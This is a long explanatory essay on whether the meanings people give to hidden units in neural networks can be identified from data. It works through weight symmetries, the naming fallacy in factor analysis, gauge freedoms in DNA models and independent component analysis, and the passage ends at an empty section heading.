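# Can the Meaning Given to a Hidden Unit in a Neural Network Be Identified?

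## What a name for a hidden unit claims

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through a chain of simple calculations. The input might be a day's weather readings and the output a forecast of whether a crop will wilt, or the input might be a picture of a handwritten numeral and the output its value. A hidden layer is a set of numbers that the network computes together between input and output, and each of those numbers is a hidden unit. A unit's value for a given input is its activation. To compute it, a unit usually multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum.

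Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program compares the network's outputs with recorded outcomes, case by case, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the difference. Often the records contain only the outcomes. They show that the crop wilted on 3 July, but not what value any hidden unit should have had that day.

A hydrologist who finds a hidden unit whose value rises with rain and falls with sunshine may call it "soil moisture". A biologist may label a layer in a protein model "folding energy", and someone studying a network that recognizes numerals may call one unit "digit 3". Whether data can show that such a name is right depends first on what the person using it means to claim, and people mean quite different things.

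### Different hidden layers, the same outputs

Write x for the input, h for the part of the network that computes the hidden layer, and g for the part that computes the output from that layer. The whole network is then

y = g(h(x)).

Now take any invertible function T, that is, any function that another function, T⁻¹, can undo. Build a second network whose hidden layer is T(h(x)) and whose later part first applies T⁻¹ and then g. Its output is

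g(T⁻¹(T(h(x)))) = g(h(x)) = y.

The two networks are observationally equivalent. They give the same output for every possible input, so no amount of output data can distinguish them, even though their hidden layers contain different values.

Suppose a network forecasts wilting from the week's rain in millimetres and the average daily hours of sun. It has one hidden unit, m = rain − 2 × sun, and forecasts wilting when m is below 0. Its owner calls the unit "soil moisture". A second network has the hidden unit −3m + 5 instead. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality, so to make the same forecasts, the second network must forecast wilting when its unit is above 5.

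| Plot | Rain | Sun | m | −3m + 5 | Forecast of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | −1 | healthy |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | healthy |
| C | 3 | 2 | −1 | 8 | wilts |
| D | 2 | 4 | −6 | 23 | wilts |

The second unit rises as the ground dries out, so its owner would more naturally call it "dryness". The wilting records don't favor either label. T doesn't have to be a straight-line rule either. A third network's unit could hold eᵐ, with the network forecasting wilting when that value is below 1. Moving from m = 0 to m = 1 would then raise the unit by about 1.7, while moving from m = 7 to m = 8 would raise it by nearly 1,900. So even whether equal changes in the unit mean equal changes in moisture depends on which network someone happened to train.

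With more than one hidden unit, T can also mix them. Let one unit be water gained, a = rain, and another water lost, b = 2 × sun, with wilting when a − b is negative. Another layer could hold a + b and a − b instead. It carries the same information, since half the sum of its units is a and half their difference is b, but neither unit is water gained. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives the example of a unit 37 that responds to the face of somebody's grandmother. Shalizi argues that there are completely equivalent networks in which no single unit does this, and attributes finding such a unit to luck in where the optimizer started. The argument is exact for a purely linear network, where the first set of weights can be multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next set by its inverse. The nonlinear functions between layers complicate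 this, as Shalizi acknowledges. If the design of the later layers is fixed, they cannot undo every T, so far fewer changes of weights may leave the network's outputs exactly the same.

Statisticians call the missing property identifiability. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable when two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of observations. Its example of a model that fails this test is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number z from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, keeps it hidden, and reports heads if z is above 0. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. A million more tosses would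 give a more precise estimate of the chance of heads but would not narrow down μ. The wilting forecast has the same structure: a hidden number, a threshold, and a record of which side the number fell on.

Hyvärinen and colleagues call it futile to interpret the estimated quantities of a model that is not identifiable. They relax the definition by allowing a quantity to be identifiable up to a stated transformation. For example, the data might determine everything about a hidden quantity except its scale, which few people would consider a problem.

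### Two different unknowns

That verdict of futility fits one situation better than another, and people often run the two together.

Sometimes researchers cannot see inside the network itself, for example because a company runs it behind an interface that returns only outputs. More often in science, they cannot see inside a plant or a cell, and their network is a guess at how it works. Then m, −3m + 5 and eᵐ are rival accounts of what happens inside the plant or cell, and researchers cannot tell from the outputs which is correct.

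An engineer who has trained a network and kept the file can read every weight and print every activation, and so can check whether the unit holds m or −3m + 5. But real ground also drains and draws water up from below, so a formula in rain and sun may follow its moisture closely or badly. The engineer can't tell which by studying the weights, and would need a measurement of the soil itself.

The inserted T still matters to this engineer, but only because it shows that accurate forecasts don't support the name. If the network predicts wilting correctly 95 times in 100, so does every rival built from it by some T, so that accuracy isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

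Some names refer to quantities in an algorithm rather than in the world, and these can be computed from the input. In long addition, for example, anyone can work out the carried 1 from the two numbers being added. Someone who calls a unit "the carry" can therefore compute the true carry for any sum and compare it with the unit's activation.

### Four claims, and the evidence for each

A person who calls a unit "soil moisture" may be making any of four claims. They run roughly from weak to strong.

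1. The unit varies with soil moisture.
2. The unit equals soil moisture, up to the units of measurement.
3. The rest of the network uses the unit as soil moisture.
4. Soil moisture exists in the world and brings about the wilting.

To show that a unit varies with moisture, someone has to measure the moisture in a number of plots and compare the readings with the unit's activations. A high correlation supports the claim, but it is weak support for the name because many quantities rise and fall together. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026), which tests a method for writing names for unlabelled variables, reports an example from vehicle data. On a straight drive, the speed channels correlated with one another at +1.00, so nothing in the data distinguished them, and the scoring counted one as an identification and two as misses. If those channels record different wheels, a drive with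 bends would distinguish them. Testing the wilting network requires similarly varied data. In weeks when sunshine hardly changes, rain alone will track moisture about as well as m does, and only plots that are both wet and sunny, or dry and overcast, can distinguish the candidates.

Equality up to units of measurement is a stricter demand. Celsius and Fahrenheit are one quantity on two scales, because a straight-line rule converts either into the other. If moisture is m, then m and −3m + 5 both qualify, though the name should note that the second falls as moisture rises. eᵐ fails, although it rises with moisture. The evidence has to cover the whole range from parched to soaked, and the points should fall on a straight line. Among plots with the same meter reading, the activation should also no longer depend on rain or sun, which a correlation with moisture doesn't test. If the activation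 still depends on either, the unit encodes something besides moisture.

A unit can pass all these tests and still have no effect on the forecast. The later weights on it may be zero, or the later part of the network may get its information about rain and sun by another route. To detect this, one has to change the unit and watch the output, because comparing the unit with meter readings is not enough. Take plot C, where m is −1 and the forecast is wilting, and overwrite the unit with 2, the value from plot A, leaving the weather inputs unchanged. If the rest of the network treats the unit as moisture, the forecast should switch to healthy. One such switch is weak evidence, since any influential unit can flip an output. The evidence becomes persuasive when the forecast changes at the values where a change in moisture should change it, and stays the same elsewhere. The list is not strictly ordered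 at this point, because a network whose unit computes eᵐ can use that unit as moisture even though it does not equal moisture up to a change of measurement units.

The fourth claim is about plants and soil, so evidence for it has to come from them. Someone might water plot C by hand, which would make the soil wetter without changing the recorded rain and sun, and see whether the leaves still wilt. If they don't, moisture matters to wilting. The network will still forecast wilting for plot C, because its inputs have not changed. That forecast would be wrong even if the unit satisfied the first three claims on every plot that depends on rain alone.

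### Factors, and program parts with hopeful names

Psychologists have argued for decades about the strongest of these claims as it applies to factor analysis. This method explains the correlations among many measured scores, such as answers to a questionnaire, by a few latent variables, or factors, which are assumed but not measured. The researcher then looks at which scores correlate with a factor and gives it a name, such as "verbal ability". The error of treating that name as a discovery is called the naming fallacy.

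*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 passage in which Brian Everitt says that investigators name their factors and then go on "to imply that these factors have a reality of their own". A year before Everitt, Cliff (1983) warned in *Some Cautions Concerning the Application of Causal Modeling Methods* that reading a fitted causal model literally can lead to conclusions of questionable value, because unobserved variables may be at work and a measured variable is not the same thing as its theoretical counterpart. *Psychology 454*, a set of lecture slides by Revelle (2012), adapts from Rex Kline's textbook a list of 44 ways to fool oneself with such models, including "Believing that naming a factor means it is understood". Philosophers treat the problem as one of underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one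 theory. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, treats the step from test scores to intelligence as an example.

Everitt went further and held that latent variables will never be anything beyond what the observed variables contain and the model specifies. That is too strong for soil moisture, which anyone can measure by weighing a sample before and after drying it in an oven. His scepticism has more force for names like "verbal ability", which have no comparable direct measurement. Still, he allowed that a latent variable can be a helpful stand-in for a theoretical idea.

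More recent work makes the complaint testable. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) objects to the habit of inferring a single real underlying variable from the good fit of a one-factor model. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) adds that good fit gives no evidence on whether the factor, rather than the separate answers, has any causal effect, and that data can refute the causal reading. If a one-point rise in the factor raises the answer to one question by 2 points and the answer to another by 1, then a therapy that works only by raising the factor must move the first answer twice as far as the second. If the second moves and the first does not, the therapy's effect cannot have come through the single factor. Passing such a test is consistent with the causal reading but does not prove it.

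McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained of "wishful mnemonics", labels such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs. In a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead himself most of all. He suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Nearly the same test can be applied to hidden units. A researcher could call the unit "unit 34", present the meter readings and the overwriting experiments, and ask whether a stranger would name it "soil moisture". Mitchell grants that experts may know such names are only shorthand, but argues that the shorthand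 misleads the public and can shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing.

### Consistent hidden layers and correct ones

A name would seem safer if training the network again from scratch always produced the same unit. To reason this way is to conflate two properties that Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Both properties concern an ideal case with unlimited data, where training reaches the lowest possible error.

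Statistical identifiability means that separate training runs reach the same hidden representation, up to a stated transformation. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden layers of any two networks that reach the lowest error. The property holds if some transformation R from an agreed class, such as rotations or reorderings of the units, brings them together within a tolerance ε:

‖h₁ − R(h₂)‖ ≤ ε.

Structural identifiability means that the hidden representation matches a real unmeasured quantity u, again up to a stated transformation. For every network that reaches the lowest error, some R in the class must give

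‖R(h₁) − u‖ ≤ ε.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish representations that are consistent from those that are consistently "correct". If two hidden layers both match u after a suitable transformation, then a transformation also links them to each other, with some loss of precision, so correct representations are consistent. But consistent representations may not be correct. Ten training runs might all produce a rescaled copy of rain − 2 × sun, while the true moisture of the plots also depends on how steeply they slope. The runs would agree perfectly but all leave out drainage. Biologists face this problem with microscope images of cells. The images differ between laboratories and microscopes for reasons unrelated to the cells, so a unit that reappears in every run may track which microscope was used.

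Agreement between runs therefore establishes none of the four claims, though it is necessary for a name meant to apply to more than one trained copy. Structural identifiability does establish equality up to units of measurement if the only allowed transformations are changes of scale and zero point. It does not establish whether the later part of the network uses the unit. It also cannot establish that the quantity exists, because its definition already includes u. Nelson and colleagues have to assume some unobserved component of the process that produced the data before they can ask whether a network recovers it.

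## Listing the hidden layers that give the same outputs

Inserting an arbitrary function T into a network usually changes its architecture (the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the nonlinear activation function that the units apply), because the later layers then have to contain T⁻¹. Fixing the architecture therefore narrows the alternatives to the weight settings that compute the same function within it. Which settings those are depends mostly on the activation function.

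Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, or shape (2,3,1) for short. Hidden unit j computes

hⱼ = σ(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + bⱼ),

where σ is the activation function, and the output is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + c. Two common choices for σ are ReLU, which returns t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

### Changes that pass through the activation function

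Reordering the units leaves the outputs unchanged for any σ. Swapping units 1 and 2, along with their weights, only changes the order in which the same three terms are added. Three units have 3! = 6 orders, so the position "unit 1" has no meaning of its own.

With ReLU, each unit also has a free scale. For any positive λ, ReLU(λt) = λ·ReLU(t), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged. The factor has to be positive because ReLU turns 3 into 3 but −3 into 0, so reversing the sign before the function isn't the same as reversing it afterwards. Rescaling keeps a ReLU unit's direction and the point at which it switches on, which helps anyone who wants to name the unit. In the wilting example, this rules out −3m + 5 as a rival to m = rain − 2 × sun.

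Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Doubling the incoming weights and bias cannot be offset by halving the outgoing weights, because tanh(2) is about 0.96 while 2 × tanh(1) is about 1.52. A layer of three tanh units has 2³ = 8 sign combinations and 6 orders, which give 48 equivalent versions of the layer. So if a tanh unit's output rises with soil moisture, there is another network with the same outputs in which the matching unit's output falls as soil moisture rises.

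When the hidden layer is purely linear, with σ(t) = t, far more layers give the same outputs. As in Shalizi's argument about the grandmother unit, the outputs stay the same if the layer is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the outgoing weights by its inverse, so the layer can be rotated, stretched or mixed.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, give the condition that covers all these cases. An invertible matrix A, applied just before the activation function, is harmless if some other invertible matrix B has the same effect just after it:

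σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

The next layer can then undo B. Most rotations fail this condition. For example, let A rotate a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, and let σ be ReLU. Without the rotation, ReLU maps both (1, 0) and (1, −1) to (1, 0), because it replaces −1 with 0. With the rotation first, the two pairs become (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. B would have to map (1, 0) to both of these pairs, which no matrix can do. The exceptions are rotations that only reorder units and change their signs. A quarter turn, for example, swaps two units and reverses the sign of one, so it meets the condition for tanh but not for ReLU.

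### Whether the list is complete

These changes never affect the outputs. It is much harder to show that no other changes preserve them, and for some weights this isn't true. If a unit's outgoing weight is 0, its incoming weights can take any value. If two units are exact copies with outgoing weights 1 and 2, changing those weights to 3 and 0 gives the same outputs. In both cases, the network could produce the same outputs with one fewer unit.

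Other coincidences need no spare unit. Let r be the week's rain above the seasonal average and s its sunshine above average, so that either can be negative. One ReLU network of shape (2,3,1) outputs

max(0, r) + max(0, s) + max(0, −r − s),

and another outputs

max(0, −r) + max(0, −s) + max(0, r + s).

For r = 1 and s = −3, the sums are 1 + 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 0. The sums are equal for every other week too, because max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, and r, s and −r − s add up to 0. However, no reordering or rescaling turns one layer into the other. The owner of the first network would name its units "surplus rain", "surplus sun" and "combined shortfall", while the owner of the second would name them "missing rain", "missing sun" and "combined surplus".

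This trick depends on an exact cancellation. If one outgoing weight changes from 1 to 1.01, reversing the units no longer gives the same function. Mathematicians call weights generic when they avoid coincidences of a specified kind, and weights drawn at random are almost always generic. Most theorems on the subject assume that the weights are generic in some sense.

The main results for tanh networks date from the 1990s. Sussmann (1992) gave conditions under which a network with one hidden layer and no removable unit has unique weights, apart from order and signs. Fefferman (1994) proved that, under a few generic conditions, two deep tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same architecture and the same weights up to reordering and sign flips, as summarized in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres,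 2023).

ReLU networks need a different approach, which starts from the shape of the function. With two inputs, the output is a surface made of flat pieces, and it folds wherever a unit switches on or off. A unit in the first hidden layer folds the surface along the straight line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0. The position of that line fixes the unit's incoming weights and constant up to a common factor. Once that factor is chosen, the sharpness of the fold fixes the outgoing weight. Each fold therefore gives three numbers, two for the line and one for the sharpness, so three folds and the output's constant give 10. Counting the weights leads to the same total. The (2,3,1) network has 9 numbers entering its hidden units, 3 outgoing weights and 1 output constant, which makes 13, but each of the three hidden units can be rescaled without changing the function, which leaves 10.

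In deeper networks, a later unit's fold line bends where it crosses the fold of an earlier unit, so the crossings show which unit comes first. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this to reconstruct networks from their outputs. They required each unit's fold to cross the fold of every unit in the neighbouring layers. However, a fold doesn't show on which side the unit is active. In the last hidden layer, this can remain undetermined, as in the rain and sunshine example.

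Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before it. They proved that each has some setting of the weights that any other generic setting with the same outputs must match, up to reordering and positive rescaling. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved uniqueness for deep networks that satisfy a stated condition, and their result requires the outputs to match only on a suitable part of the input space, such as the inputs that occur in practice. So if a ReLU network of known architecture generated the data and the condition holds, a second network of that architecture with zero expected error must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling. It will then also give the right output for inputs outside that part of the space.

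In January 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues listed the ReLU case as a well-known open problem with only partial results. In May, Grillo and Montúfar settled a large part of it in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026). They prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer has some identifiable settings of the weights, meaning that any other setting that gives the same function differs only by reordering hidden units and positive rescaling. They compare against all settings, including the non-generic ones that Phuong and Lampert had to leave out.

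"Most" in that title refers to architectures, not settings of the weights. The identifiable weights form an open set, so a small enough change to an identifiable setting leaves it identifiable. But Grillo and Montúfar don't know how large the set is, so an engineer can't conclude that trained weights belong to it. The theorem doesn't cover architectures that have a layer with a single unit, and Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these have no identifiable weights.

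They also give an example in which two networks with special weights compute the same function of x₁ and x₂ but have different first hidden layers. The first hidden layer holds x₁ and x₂ in one network, and x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ − 1 in the other, with negative values set to zero in both. A researcher who knew only the outputs could not tell whether the network keeps the inputs separate at first or combines them straight away.

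### Redundancy when no unit can be removed

Grillo and Montúfar show that ReLU networks can remain ambiguous even when they have no spare units. An engineer who removes every spare unit therefore can't assume that the remaining ones are unambiguous.

The construction relies on units that never switch off. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit in the next layer with positive weights and a positive constant always receives a positive total. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the unit is linear in practice. If a layer has two such units, p and q, they can be mixed like units in a linear layer. The network could compute p + 0.1q and 0.1p + q instead, with the following weights adjusted to match. Any invertible 2 × 2 matrix works if it is close enough to the identity to keep the weights and constants positive. Such a matrix has four free numbers, two that only rescale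 the units and two that mix them.

However, neither unit is redundant when there are two or more outputs. The pair can send different combinations of p and q to different outputs, whereas a single unit could only send each output a fixed multiple of the same quantity.

Grillo and Montúfar prove that such weights exist in every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer including the input and output, and at least four units in the last hidden layer. These weights form an open set, so a small enough change to them leaves the network just as ambiguous. That makes them more troubling than the rain and sunshine example, where a slight change to one weight removes the problem. The same architecture thus has whole regions of weights where the hidden layer is unique and others where it isn't.

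Real data can make the problem more common. A first-layer unit that depends on the inputs must switch off for some conceivable input, but it may stay active for every recorded one. Rain and hours of sunshine are never negative, so a ReLU layer that holds rain and 2 × sun passes both through unchanged. Replacing them with rain + 2 × sun and rain + 4 × sun, and adjusting the next layer's weights to match, would not alter the forecast for any possible week. Before naming the units of a ReLU layer, a researcher can check for this by listing the units that are active on every record. If there are two or more in the same layer, they can be mixed without changing the outputs for those records.

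### Networks that use powers

In polynomial networks each unit raises its total to a fixed power r, so σ(t) = tʳ. They permit reordering and rescaling by any factor except 0, because (at)ʳ = aʳtʳ. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, connect the problem to known results on splitting arrays of numbers into simple components, and they obtain conditions that anyone can check with pencil and paper. For a network without added constants that has d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs, almost all weights are unique up to the symmetries if

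r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1),

with at least two inputs and two hidden units.

With three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the right-hand side is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2, so squaring is enough. With one output, it is 3. Although the condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, squaring does fail with one output. A network that outputs x² + y² computes the same function as one that outputs ((x + y)/√2)² + ((x − y)/√2)². For x = 3 and y = 1, both give 10. The second network's hidden layer is the first's rotated by 45 degrees. This rotation doesn't pass through the squaring function in Shahverdi and colleagues' sense, but it preserves the sum of the squares, and the output depends only on that sum. Adding a second output, such as x² + 2y², removes the ambiguity.

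Usevich and colleagues show that a deep polynomial network can be checked two consecutive weight layers at a time. If each pair passes a slightly stricter test, the whole network is finitely identifiable, which means that for almost any setting of its weights, only finitely many truly different settings give the same outputs. Architectures whose layers never widen qualify under mild conditions. This guarantee is stronger than the one for ReLU in one respect, because it covers all weights except a set of measure zero, which random weights have zero probability of falling in. But there may still be more than one setting that gives the same outputs, each with its own hidden layer to interpret.

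### Counting the directions that change the outputs

The usual check for a particular trained network is the rank of its Jacobian, a table with one row for each output on each input and one column for each weight or constant. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight or constant changes. The rank is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights and constants alters at least one of the listed outputs.

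For the (2,3,1) ReLU network, the rank can't exceed 10 because the three rescalings never change an output. If the rank is 10, rescaling is the only way to change the weights near their present values without changing the listed outputs. If it is 8, the weights can also move in two further directions without changing those outputs, at least for very small steps. Grillo and Montúfar define an architecture's functional dimension as the highest rank over all weights and finite sets of inputs. For the architectures in their main theorem, it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, which here is 13 − 3 = 10.

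A low rank may be caused by the data. Eight inputs with one output each give a table with eight rows, so the rank is at most 8 whatever the network. If one of the three units is inactive on every record, its two incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weight have no effect, and the rank is at most 7. More records will raise this limit only if some of them activate the unit. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe earlier work on when a well-chosen finite set of inputs is enough to fix a ReLU network's weights locally, up to rescaling. Rounding during the calculation also turns exact zeros into very small numbers, so the analyst has to decide which numbers are small enough to count as zero.

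A high rank has a different weakness, because it only concerns nearby weights. The network with "surplus rain", "surplus sun" and "combined shortfall" has the full rank of 10 on a varied set of inputs, yet its counterpart with the reversed units gives exactly the same outputs. The two sets of weights are far apart, so a test of small changes to the first doesn't find the second.

How far one rank calculation can be trusted also depends on the activation function. Usevich and colleagues note that in a polynomial network without added constants, the rank at almost any weights determines whether the architecture is finitely identifiable, so computing it at one random setting is informative. The rank of a ReLU network varies from region to region, so it has to be computed at the weights whose units someone wants to name.

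### Gauge freedoms in models of DNA

Biologists face the same ambiguity in much simpler models. For example, an additive model predicts how strongly a protein binds to a short stretch of DNA by starting from a constant and adding one number for the letter (A, C, G or T) at each position. If we add 2 to the numbers for all four letters at position 3 and subtract 2 from the constant, every prediction stays the same, because every sequence has exactly one letter at position 3.

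*Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the physicists' term gauge freedom for such a direction, along which parameters change but predictions do not. An additive model has one gauge freedom for each position, and adding terms for pairs of letters creates many more. A model of ten DNA positions with all pairs has 761 parameters and 325 gauge freedoms, according to a formula in a companion paper, *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney, 2025). As with the simulated coin, more data can't reduce the number of gauge freedoms, because the ambiguity comes from the form of the model (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, *Gaugefixer*, 2026).

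Researchers get a single set of parameters by adding a constraint, which they call fixing the gauge. Suppose a site has one position, and the binding scores are 6 for A, 3 for C, 1 for G and 2 for T. Three common constraints give three different sets of parameters for these scores.

| Constraint | Constant | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four letters sum to zero | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
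| The reference letter, here G, is zero | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The best letter is zero | 6 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −4 |

C has no effect, a positive effect or a negative effect, depending on the row. All three statements are correct once they include the comparison, because C equals the average, is 2 above G and is 3 below A. The difference between A and C is 3 in every row, so the data can determine it. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues show the same thing for a real protein, CRP from the bacterium *E. coli*. Its binding model has different parameters in each of three gauges but the same differences between letters at every position.

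Fixing the gauge is therefore a convention, like measuring altitude from sea level, and it reveals nothing about CRP. This is easy to forget when software returns only one answer. Many fitting programs penalize large parameters, and a common penalty (a weighted sum of their squares) is enough to select one gauge. But the fitted values then depend on the choice of penalty as well as the biology. Unlike fixing the gauge, the penalty also changes the predictions.

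Using fewer parameters can remove gauge freedoms, but it can also make the model harder to interpret. For an alphabet of three letters, two parameters are enough to describe the differences: A gets θ₁, B gets θ₂ and C gets −θ₁ − θ₂. This removes the ambiguity, but C no longer has a parameter of its own. Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney find that in many models, and possibly in all nontrivial ones, parameters can stand for the effects of individual letters only if gauge freedoms are present. In these models, a researcher who wants one parameter per letter also has to accept an arbitrary convention.

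The scale of a ReLU unit is also a gauge freedom. An engineer can fix the scale by requiring the squares of each unit's incoming weights to add up to 1. Without some such rule, the claim that the "moisture" unit is twice as active as the "sunshine" unit is meaningless, because rescaling either unit changes the ratio. A rule gives the ratio a definite value, but that value depends partly on the rule chosen.

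### From recovered weights to names

Outside mathematics, two networks almost never compute exactly the same function, and nearly equal functions can have very different weights. Three ReLU units can produce a spike, as in

100·max(0, x + 0.0001) − 200·max(0, x) + 100·max(0, x − 0.0001).

Its output is never further than 0.01 from zero, so on most data nobody could tell it from a network whose weights are all 0. But a function with a slope of 100 needs some large weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a general result: for any depth, any activation function in practical use and at least three units in the first hidden layer, there are networks whose outputs shrink towards zero everywhere while their weights must grow without limit. A small prediction error therefore doesn't show that the weights are close to the true ones, even where zero error would. For the same reason, the theorems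 don't imply that separate training runs will end with matching hidden units.

The theorems also assume that the function comes from a network of a known type. Fefferman's result and Rolnick and Kording's method can recover the number of layers and units, but only for networks built from tanh or ReLU units. A wilting plant is not such a network, so even if only one set of weights gives the function fitted to the plant's records, the plant may work in some other way.

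Even if the outputs fix a unit's incoming weights as 1 for rain and −2 for sun, up to a positive factor, someone who knows only the outputs still needs measurements of the soil to justify the name "soil moisture". An engineer who can read the weights from a file needs the same measurements.

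## Finding assumptions that identify hidden causes

The networks discussed so far have a hidden layer between a recorded input and a recorded output. Many researchers have only test scores, photographs or sound recordings, and they assume that a few unmeasured causes produced them, such as abilities, nutrients in the soil or the voices of several speakers. They fit a model to infer these causes from the data, and then they name the model's hidden units.

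If some causes s and a function of them reproduce the data, then for any invertible transformation T, T(s) and a function that first undoes T still reproduce it too. But researchers can now make assumptions about the causes as well as the function, for example that the causes are unrelated to one another. Each assumption rules out some choices of T, and a name for a cause is only as well supported as the assumptions that rule out the alternatives.

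### Rotating the factors of a test

Factor analysis describes a person's scores x as

x = Lf + e.

Here f lists the person's factors, and L is a table of loadings, which give the rise in each score when a factor rises by 1. The term e is the part of each score that is unrelated to the factors and to the other scores. The usual model assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The covariance matrix of the scores, a table of how strongly each pair varies together, is then

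LL′ + Ψ,

where L′ is L with its rows and columns exchanged and Ψ contains the variances of e.

For any rotation R, we can replace L with LR and f with R′f without changing the scores, because RR′ is the identity. The covariance matrix also stays the same, because (LR)(LR)′ = LRR′L′ = LL′. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1. Here are the loadings of four tests before and after a rotation by 45 degrees.

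| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Geometry | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

A psychologist would call the first pair of factors "verbal ability" and "numerical ability". The second pair looks like "general ability" and "verbal rather than numerical talent". Both pairs give vocabulary and arithmetic a covariance of 0.32 (0.16 + 0.16 for the first pair and 0.50 − 0.18 for the second). The rotation also changes people's scores. Someone who scores 1 on both original factors scores 1.41 on the first rotated factor and 0 on the second.

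If the factors and e follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), the means and covariances determine the whole distribution of the scores, so a larger sample or a better statistic cannot distinguish the two pairs. Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that n scores have only about n²/2 different covariances, which is too few to determine n² loadings. Factor-analysis programs usually pick the rotation that makes the table of loadings easiest to read, with many loadings near zero. Unless there is reason to believe the true loadings have this pattern, the choice is a convention, like fixing the gauge in a model of DNA.

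### Non-Gaussian sources

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) starts from a similar equation, x = As. It has as many hidden sources s as recorded signals x, an invertible matrix of weights A, and no noise term. The decisive difference is that ICA requires the sources to be independent and not to follow bell curves. Independence means that the value of one source gives no information about the others, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

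Two coin flips show how this removes the rotation. Let s₁ and s₂ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which are still uncorrelated with variance 1, so factor analysis can't distinguish them from the sources. But exactly one of them is always 0, so they are dependent and can't be the sources. Two Gaussian sources with equal variances instead form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the rotated variables are as independent as the original ones.

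Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. The data can first be rescaled so that only a rotation A remains unknown. Suppose that A turns independent sources into components that are also independent. The logarithm of the joint density of independent variables is a sum with one term for each variable, so its mixed second derivatives are all 0. This leads to the equation

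ADA′ = C,

where C and D are diagonal (all their entries off the diagonal are 0) and D contains the second derivatives of the sources' log densities. If the entries of D differ from one another, the only rotations and reflections that satisfy the equation are those that reorder the axes or flip them. The log density of a Gaussian is a parabola, whose second derivative is the same everywhere. If all the sources are Gaussian with variance 1, D is therefore a multiple of the identity, and every rotation satisfies the equation. The proof still works if just one source is Gaussian.

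ICA can't determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its column in A leaves the data unchanged, so setting every source's variance to 1 is again a convention. An engineer who uses ICA to separate the voices in a set of microphone recordings therefore can't learn from it how loudly anyone spoke or which track belongs to which speaker, though listening to the tracks will usually reveal who is speaking.

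Researchers can check some consequences of these assumptions. If two recovered components have bell-shaped histograms, the data don't determine the rotation between them. If the recovered components are still dependent, the data didn't come from a linear mixture of independent sources. But finding independent components doesn't prove that the causes of interest were independent. If practice in reading also improves arithmetic, for example, ICA may return reading ability and the part of arithmetic ability that doesn't depend on reading. A researcher would have to measure arithmetic ability to discover that the second component is only part of it.

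### Curved functions bring the ambiguity back

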